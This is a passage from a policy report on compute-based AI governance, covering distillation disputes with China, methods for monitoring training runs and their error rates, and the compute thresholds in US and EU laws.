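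This substitution costs money on every task, which limits its use. Running a weaker model at great length for thousands of purposes still takes a lot of chips. The limit is much less reassuring where one success is enough. In October 2026, researchers used GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per attack. No training threshold would apply to someone who did the same with malicious intent.

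### Distillation and the dispute with China

In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to questions and trains a second model on them, using less compute. The second model (the student)'s training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the first (the teacher). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute.

Savings on that scale don't seem to carry over to broad ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes from several cases that distillation can cut the compute needed to get near the frontier several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Small students also perform much worse than their teachers. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science, while a 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1% and a 1.5-billion-parameter one 33.8%.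 A student can also match its teacher on popular tests but do worse elsewhere.

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, using a grey market of intermediaries to get round regional blocks. They also say the companies built their development strategy around distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5.

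The advisory gives few details that outsiders could check, and some of its dates are hard to reconcile. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek used GPT-5 and other models to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after the original versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later updates to those models, but they don't say so.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless in a statement reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also defended distillation as a neutral and common technique, said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*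 (2026).

Chinese researchers have described distilling American models in their own papers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 documents, mentions a Shanghai team that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them to train an Alibaba model. The practice is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Sources disagree about how much it explains the progress of Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason they had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Epoch's estimate fits the second view better, because several-fold savings are a large help to a company with a tenth of its rival's compute but don't make up the whole difference.

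### How much does compute still matter?

Developers with far less training compute are close behind the leaders but have not caught up, as they would have if compute no longer mattered. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model on public sale had first reached the scores of the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

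Other measures give longer gaps. In October, Epoch AI found that open models lagged by six to seven months in hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The private-test figure is probably closer to the true gap in general ability. None of these comparisons includes the closed companies' unreleased models, so the true gap is larger.

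China's developers manage this with much less hardware. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. These figures overstate the gap somewhat, since Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts that rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents this year. Even so, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined.

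A rough calculation shows how far a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should lag behind. Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year for both developers and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year. The follower's effective compute then grows fiftyfold a year, and it reaches the leader's present level after log 10 ÷ log 50 ≈ 0.59 years, or about seven months. If methods improve only threefold a year, it takes about ten months. The lags on private tests are about that long, and those on public tests are shorter, as one would expect if distillation and training towards well-known tests help followers. The calculation leaves out too much to show how large each effect is, but the observed gaps are consistent with compute still being the main difference between leaders and followers.

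New capabilities are still likely to appear first in the largest training runs, but a year later models trained with much less compute may have them too. DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 on some tests within months of o1's release. Epoch estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of the EU's threshold, and its speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10^25. An authority that monitors only the largest runs gets some months' warning before a dangerous capability spreads, provided that it learns what the leading model can do.

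### What each remedy would require a monitor to see

The simplest fix is to move the threshold, but Heim and Koessler give reasons to move it in either direction. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. The reasons to raise it are that experience may show models of a certain size to be harmless, and that cheaper training brings more small developers under the rules. A threshold that fell tenfold a year from 10^26 FLOP would reach 10^24 in two years, and a monitor would then have to detect runs small enough for 320 H100s to finish in three months. It would need customer records from many cloud companies and some idea of who owns small clusters.

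*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four would make training illegal above a set amount of compute, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The strictest would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of later training and regulate any cluster faster than 16 H100s. A regulator could instead set its threshold in effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the gain from better methods. That would track capability more closely, but the monitor would have to examine each developer's algorithms and data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets.

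Capability tests are a much closer measure of danger than training compute. To run them, a monitor has to know that the model exists and have access to it, preferably with its safeguards off and at several points during training. It also needs staff who can draw out the model's full abilities. Heim and Koessler therefore put tests after a compute filter, and that order still makes sense for frontier models. For a distilled model that never crosses the compute threshold, something else would have to trigger the test, such as the model's release or, as they suggest, its number of users.

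A third approach bases a company's duties on its total compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what an authority can measure, and a company's total spending on chips is fairly easy to measure. A monitor would see the company's accounts, its cloud contracts and how much of its compute went to training, experiments, internal agents and customers. The total would include the compute behind an ability whether it came from pre-training, reinforcement learning or long reasoning. The monitor would have to add the compute of subsidiaries and partners, or a company could use them to keep its reported total low. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no existing regime has an independent technical means of detecting runs that developers split across reporting boundaries.

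This looks like the best available rule for finding the developers most likely to produce a new danger, but it does little about the developers who follow them. The run of 320 H100s for 90 days comes to about 690,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $3.5 million even at $5 an hour. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a threshold of $100 million a year, about 29 times that amount.

Rules on the computation used to run models could reach some of the followers and their customers. Ansari assesses twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting it, such as requiring cloud companies to identify large customers and proving which model answered a request. Fifteen of them use technology that companies already sell. Monitoring would intrude on privacy far more than reporting a training total does, because a monitor would see who uses a model, how heavily and sometimes for what. Distillation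 also leaves traces in usage records. The US agencies advise AI companies to look for new accounts that run at maximum volume from the start and to compare suspicious patterns with other providers.

These measures depend on someone controlling the user's access to the model, so they become much less effective once people run downloaded models on their own machines. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Ansari also rates none of the twenty measures as adequate against a state that operates the models itself.

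## How can a training run be monitored, and how reliable is each method?

Baker and colleagues say a verifier must confirm declared computing and rule out undeclared computing. No single method can do both. Re-running part of a training run can confirm a declaration, but finding a secret site requires another method. Satellite images might reveal one, though they can't confirm a FLOP count.

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates twenty mechanisms as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no fundamental research), in need of research and development, or speculative. The table gives the ratings for the main methods. Ansari covers only hardware and inspections, so the rating for whistleblowers and interviews comes from Baker and colleagues.

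| Method | Who measures what | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records and customer checks | The cloud company records identity, chips and hours | Who rented how much compute | Records: now. Customer checks: near-term |
| Workload classification | The cloud company or an auditor analyses usage data | Whether a job looks like training | Now if the operator cooperates, otherwise near-term |
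| Power and satellite monitoring | An outside authority measures electricity and heat | That a large site exists and is busy | Now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI |
| Location checks | A chip maker or regulator times signals | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Metering built into chips | The chip counts its own operations | How much computation took place | Needs research |
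| Limits on links | Inspectors restrict traffic between groups of chips | That the groups can't easily train one model together | Speculative in chips, near-term with outside equipment |
| Re-running part of a job | A verifier repeats some of the training | That a declared run happened as described | Needs research |
| Inspections | Inspectors visit the site | How many chips are there, and what the logs contain | Now |
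| Whistleblowers and interviews | Employees tell an authority what they know | Any kind of violation | Close to ready |

The mechanisms that rival states would need most are the least developed. Audited reporting within one country relies mostly on records and site visits, so a government can begin it without new technology.

### Records and customer checks at cloud companies

Cloud companies already record which chips each customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected, to bill customers and catch fraud. From these records, they can calculate an upper limit on a customer's training compute. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training, so 10^25 FLOP would take at least 2.8 million chip-hours. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3, it would take about 7 million. If a customer has used 500,000 H100-hours, the cloud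 company can therefore rule out a run of that size on its own machines. Chips run faster at lower precision, so the company should leave some margin. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold.

The main weakness of these records is that they are incomplete. Each covers one provider, and nobody currently adds up what a customer uses across several. A regulator could do that if providers had to report totals for their largest customers, but these totals would still leave out developers that own their chips, such as Google and Meta.

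Customer checks resemble banks' "know your customer" rules. The cloud company verifies who owns and runs the customer's business and asks what the computing is for. In June 2025, RAND, a US policy research institute, published a game-theoretic analysis of how cloud providers could detect worrying uses of AI. As Ansari summarises it, the analysis recommends combining compute-based detection with customer checks, which don't depend on a compute threshold and can reveal who the user is and what they intend. A known criminal running a small job would pass a compute filter but might fail an identity check. The checks are less useful against a well-known company that under-reports its training.

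Checks also burden honest customers. A sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia said that customers there who had already passed screening and background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under American rules issued in November (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He was willing to accept the delay if the rules got chips to the right people.

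### Recognising training from usage data

A provider that knows how many chips a customer used may not know whether the customer was training a model, running one or simulating the climate. These jobs use a chip's memory, network links and arithmetic units in different proportions. A classifier is a program that learns such patterns from labelled examples. Ansari reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using data from a computing cluster at MIT. The RAND analysis suggests also measuring the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. These operations make up most of an AI model's computation.

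Even very accurate classifiers produce mostly false alarms when the thing they are looking for is rare. Suppose that 10 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are large enough to be reportable, and that a classifier is right 99% of the time about both kinds of job:

true cases flagged = 0.99 × 10 ≈ 10

false cases flagged = 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

If a classifier that is 99% accurate on both reportable and innocent jobs checked 10,000 jobs, 10 of them reportable, only about one flag in eleven would be correct. At 95% accuracy, it would flag about 500 innocent jobs and miss an average of one reportable job in every two such batches.

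The provider can avoid most of these errors by first using its billing records to rule out jobs that are far too small to matter, which will be nearly all of the 10,000. It could also run a second test on the flagged jobs. If that test were also right 99% of the time and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 10 true cases and 1 false one would remain. The errors would probably be correlated, though, because an unusual scientific program that looks like training in one kind of data may well look like training in another.

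A developer might also disguise training as something else. In April, Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. Two months later, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested one on 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised), 40 workloads that ran finished models and 19 unrelated to machine learning. The classifier used readings that chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. Its average accuracy across twenty kinds of disguise was 98.2%, but it recognised the hardest kind only 42.6% of the time.

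A more basic problem is that software on the machine collects these readings, so an operator who controls that software could invent readings or replay old ones. This is a serious weakness when a government is monitoring a cloud company, but a minor one when the cloud company is monitoring its customers, because the company then controls the software itself.

### Power meters and satellite images

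An authority can avoid relying on the operator's software by measuring electricity with its own instruments. In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. Kimpson and colleagues wrote a program that follows this rhythm in a whole facility's power supply, even when the rhythm speeds up or slows down. The program needs only two meter readings a second.

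The detection rate of at least 96% for unconcealed training comes with a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute observation. A day contains 288 such observations, so an honest facility would set off about three alarms a day if the authority acted on each one. Judging a whole day's readings together makes false alarms much rarer. The paper also tests eight ways of hiding a run, and only one regularly evades detection by the program. That method conceals training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still reveals at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, hiding a run also took roughly two to three and a half times as much compute to produce an equally good model.

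Instruments closer to the chip pick up more detail. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of seventeen language models and twenty-five other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, use of a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. They then recorded four kinds of disguised training and tested the classifier on each kind after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of three kinds but only 48–88% of the fourth, until an extra rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. An authority would need physical access to the machines to install such probes, and probably inspectors on site to guard them.

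*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so nobody has to predict how an operator might disguise training. In 23.4 hours of recordings from a GPU, it flagged at least 99.9% of the short windows that contained forbidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training was mixed with declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

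One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the observed rate held for every chip in a 16,000-chip cluster, the monitors would raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour. A practical system would have to combine signals from many chips, which should work well for large runs because they occupy thousands of chips. The monitor also depends on the permitted work being recorded honestly. An inspector would notice an incomplete recording because it causes constant alarms. But a corrupted recording can make the monitor miss hidden training without any sign of trouble, so an inspector would have to supervise the recording process.

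In April, Ansari found no published false-positive rates for detecting training from power use, and argued that regulators needed them before they could base decisions on this method. These three papers, all from September to November, provide the first such rates. But Kimpson and colleagues simulated their data centre and the other two papers used individual GPUs, so none of the rates were measured in a working data centre. Other equipment with a similar power cycle can also cause false alarms at the facility meter. The results are good enough to justify a trial in a real data centre, but a regulator couldn't yet penalise anyone based on an alarm.

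Infrared satellite images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre, but smaller training runs produce little heat to detect. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

### Location checks

A register of chips is useful only if the chips are where their owners say they are. The leading way to check this remotely is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond and have to go there and back:

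greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 1 ms therefore puts the chip within about 100 km of the server. Indirect cables and slow equipment add delay, which makes the chip look further away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

Timing a chip's reply to a server can locate the chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too imprecise to tell neighbouring data centres apart but good enough for many export-control cases. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 ms, it is at most 500 km away and can't be in mainland China. The check fails if someone extracts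 the chip's secret key. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, so the user could be a foreign customer renting it over the internet.

CSET's October 2026 report on location verification, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only signal timing and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software, GPS and methods based on network connections all fell short on security, and some had other failings. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. CSET still recommends inspections for following up on suspicious cases. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Feldgoise said it was impossible to know exactly how much smuggling the checks would deter.

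By one estimate, smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, about 28 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. IAPS, a US think tank, concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that software alone could verify chips' locations in the near future. It estimated that a network of several dozen servers for this would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

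Nvidia's location tool, Fleet Intelligence, already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use the tool, but it gave no start date. Congress was then considering the Chip Security Act, which would make location verification compulsory. According to Voltgrid News, the tool relies on signed reports that only Nvidia's two newest generations of chips support. Older chips, which can still train large models, would need another method.

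US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in selected chip shipments that they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can expose a smuggling route, but they can't replace regular checks on chips after delivery.

These methods help an authority keep its list of chips complete, so that it knows which data centres to monitor. None of them detects training, so the authority has to use other methods for the monitoring itself.

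### Mechanisms in chips and limits on links

The most direct way to measure training compute would be to have each chip count its own operations. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and data traffic. However, engineers designed them to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's built-in software can interfere with them. Ansari thinks they could help with domestic regulation when companies cooperate, but considers them the weakest option against an operator who wants to cheat.

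A stronger design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure between the AI chip and the outside world. The processor would monitor all the data going in and out, count operations and keep fingerprints of the training data. It could destroy its secret keys if someone opened the enclosure. How much it would slow the chip down is still unknown. Another proposal scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which stops working when its licence runs out. They would take up less than 1% of an H100 but would lack a single protected enclosure.

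Chips can also certify what software they are running. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't look into. A developer could use it to prove a test's result without revealing the model. When Ansari reviewed the technology, the version for AI chips did not yet support jobs that used many GPUs at once, which ruled out frontier training. Nvidia had indicated that it would add that support. Similar technology in ordinary processors has repeatedly turned out to have security flaws.

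Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need eighteen months to four years to develop full governance mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough of the chips in use. Even if the companies started now, the mechanisms would not be widespread before about mid-2032. Adding equipment to existing chips could be quicker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that engineers could design and test one form of FlexHEG in under two years and then retrofit it.

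Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the data that can pass between groups of chips. The chips in a group of, for example, 128 could exchange data freely with each other, but very little could move in or out of the group. Chips that train one model together have to share adjustments to all its parameters. For a model the size of Llama 3, that comes to 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a written question and its answer take up only a few kilobytes. The group could therefore still serve customers but would be poorly suited to joining a large training run. An inspector would only need to check that the links between groups stay slow, without seeing any code.

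The main difficulty is deciding where to set the limit. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what speed limit would prevent frontier training without hindering legitimate scientific computing, and the right figure may change as training methods improve. A limit would also block permitted training, so it suits a pause better than a law that only requires reporting.

### Re-running part of a declared job

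A verifier can test a developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of the run. The developer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals and gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of each snapshot, so that any later change can be detected. The verifier picks a few intervals at random, retrains from the snapshot at the start of each one on the recorded data, and checks whether the result matches the snapshot at the end. Tiny differences are normal because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding.

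Suppose there are 10,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 5% of them. A verifier that re-runs k intervals will miss every false one with probability

0.95^k

With 60 intervals, that is less than 5%. Re-running them would take 0.6% of the original compute, or about a week on 1,000 chips for Llama 3. The method is much worse at finding small violations. If the developer had falsified a single interval, the same 60 checks would have a 0.6% chance of catching it.

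The verifier needs a computer that both sides trust, because the check uses the developer's code, data and unfinished model. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" between countries. It should be easier within one country, where an auditor could work on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to develop tests for code and data designed to fool the check.

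Re-running confirms only the jobs a developer has declared. To rule out a violation among undeclared jobs, the verifier has to add up all the confirmed work and show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for one. This method, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, has to be very precise for the largest companies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Suppose a verifier could explain 95% of what that many chips did in a year. The unexplained 5% would be 85,000 H100-equivalents, which at Llama 3's speed per chip could perform about 10^27 FLOP in a year, slightly more than the estimated total for GPT-6 Astra.

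Power readings might help to close such gaps. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much undeclared computation a facility could run given its power use, and looks at how other information could help. Limiting the amount of undeclared computation is a different problem from recognising training, because a meter might correctly detect the rhythm of a training run but give only a rough idea of its size.

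Some researchers would prefer to verify that chips are only running approved models and not training at all. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, and suggests that such proofs could help to verify rules on the pace of AI development. The proofs don't cover training, and a data centre could produce valid ones for its declared work while using other chips for something else. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, thinks that verifying limits on training is arguably harder but would let some training continue. A government that wants to register training runs without banning them would need information that proofs about finished models don't provide.

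### Inspectors and insiders

Inspections need no new technology. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras to check that none leave, and compare what they see with the owner's records. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately wherever inspectors have access. But inspections take a lot of labour and provide only occasional snapshots unless equipment stays behind. Inspectors also can't tell what servers are computing by looking at them, so a visit is most useful when they can read the logs and talk to the people who wrote them. Ansari cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework describes this level as not yet feasible.

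The verification report by Baker and colleagues describes six layers of evidence. One uses security features in chips, and two use outside equipment, one to intercept data travelling between chips and the other to measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. The report found plausible ways to overcome every technical obstacle it identified, but the three layers that rely on people are the closest to ready.

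Nobody has a reliable error rate for whistleblowers, though a simple model shows why the number of people involved matters so much. If n people know about a violation and each has an independent probability p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who knows about a secret training run independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87% for 200 people but 18% for 20. Real employees don't decide independently. A company or state that wanted to keep a secret would choose loyal people and frighten the rest, and automation may reduce the number who need to know. Rewards and legal protection make each person more likely to report. Interviews have similar limits, since their value depends on how well people can lie. Intelligence agencies can investigate without the company's or state's permission, but they may be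 unable to show their evidence to anyone else.

Combining layers of monitoring should help because they fail for different reasons. For example, a corrupted power recording doesn't make an engineer less likely to talk about the training run. The benefit is smaller if one organisation controls the building, the machines and the staff.

Research on the technical layers is moving quickly, but the field is small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a specialist workshop in May 2026. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

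### Keeping track of smaller clusters

Many of these methods depend on the authority knowing where the large clusters are. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found that training spread over many small sites weakens schemes that rely only on registering large clusters. Rahman recommends safeguards including chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblowing, and registration thresholds based on memory as well as computing speed.

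Because so few factories make advanced chips, an authority could give each AI chip a unique ID at the factory and record every sale. Scher and Thiergart think this is more promising than searching the world for secret data centres.

Financial records provide a separate check. A company that trains a large model has to pay for chips, electricity, buildings and staff, wherever they are. A forensic accountant can compare those payments with the computing the company has declared. This works best on companies with audited accounts and worst on states that pay through secret budgets. Whistleblowers can help in either case, because someone has to buy the equipment and keep it running.

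Lower registration thresholds would cover more clusters, but would also require more universities and ordinary businesses to register. The burden could stay small if most owners only had to declare how many chips they have and where, with closer scrutiny for the largest users. An authority could then compare the number of chips sold with the number registered, and investigate when many are missing from the register.

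## Which compute rules are in force, and who enforces them?

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are the main compute-based rules now in force. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. All four laws use training compute mainly to determine which developers have duties. Those duties concern safety plans, tests and incidents, and only the EU requires developers to report their training compute. There is no public sign that any authority checks training runs while they are under way.

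The table lists these laws after four earlier American measures that lapsed or never took effect.

| Rule | Status | Compute threshold | Largest penalty | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both | Self-reporting |
| US cloud customer checks | Proposed January 2024, never adopted | None fixed | Fines or prosecution | Reporting by the cloud company |
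| US chip diffusion rule | Rescinded May 2025 | 10^26 FLOP, for exporting model weights | Export-control penalties | Binding limit on exports, not on training |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 FLOP and a cost of $100 million | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Audits of safety practices, with some binding limits |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Self-reporting, with powers to examine models and block releases |
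| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | $1 million per violation | Self-reporting |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | $1 million, then $3 million | Self-reporting |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | From January 2027, audits from January 2028 | 10^26 FLOP | $1 million, then $3 million | Audits of safety practices |

### American rules that lapsed

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is the closest the United States has come to a register of training runs. Developers had to tell the Department of Commerce about any training run above 10^26 FLOP, planned or under way. They also had to report how the model performed in safety tests and how they protected its weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could perform more than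 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s.

Companies reported their own figures and nobody had to check them, but officials would have heard about a run before it began. The threshold was high for its time. Llama 3, which came out nine months later, reached only 38% of it. The government based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it demand information from industry, and in January 2024 the White House said it had used that law to compel reports. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to set up a permanent system of quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, before the department had finished the rule. He could end the reporting duty without Congress because Congress had never passed it into law.

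Commerce's January 2024 proposal for cloud companies would have produced better evidence, because it relied on the providers' records rather than the developer's word. American providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. But the proposal covered only foreign customers, so providers would not have had to report an American company that trained the same kind of model.

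The Commerce Department issued the diffusion rule a week before Biden left office. It sorted countries into three groups, capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy, and required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. The rule would not have limited the size of the models that American companies could train in the United States.

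SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, was stronger than any of these federal measures. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Cloud companies would also have had to identify any customer who bought enough compute to train such a model.

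Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), published by the technology industry association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. According to the Carnegie Endowment, critics also said the bill could burden developers nowhere near the frontier while missing smaller models that reached worrying abilities through efficient training. DeepSeek-R1 supported the point about smaller models when it appeared four months after the veto, with training compute at about 4% of the bill's threshold. California's next law kept the threshold and dropped the audits, even though the critics' point about small models was an argument against the threshold.

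### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model trained with less compute if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold.

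The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold or after the developer knows that it will. Developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know this before training ends, according to an explanatory passage in the act that the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website. The notification must include the estimated compute and how it was calculated, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP when it is about 1% complete. If a developer obeys the rule and plans to sell the model in Europe, the Commission should therefore hear about a frontier run in its first days, or earlier.

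The Commission then relies on the developer's word. It can also request the technical documents that developers must keep, which cover the compute and energy they used. Comparing the two would be a sensible first check, because a given number of chip-hours takes a fairly predictable amount of electricity. But the developer supplies both figures, and the act does not require anyone independent to verify them.

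Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the evaluators may get access to source code, model weights, the machines that host the model, and anything that the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings if the developer appears to have broken the act.

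The power to block a release is a binding limit as this report uses the term, and the power to examine a model goes well beyond self-reporting, but neither amounts to supervision of training. Under the regulation, the Commission has to decide on each model evaluation individually. An evaluator with an employee's access might well see the logs of a current training run, but no provision makes this routine. A developer that couldn't sell its model in Europe could also continue training it elsewhere, such as in Texas.

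The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the copy of the act in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine companies for breaking the rules or for supplying misleading information, so developers have a reason to report their compute honestly even though nobody checks their figures.

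Staffing is a weaker point. Before the enforcement powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Forty people can read every notification from a handful of frontier developers, but they would find it much harder to follow all those companies' training runs while also reviewing safety tests and investigating incidents. They have some help from a panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

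### The first European cases

The Commission's first enforcement effort concerns the summer's break-ins and has little to do with compute. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office some documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as retold in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

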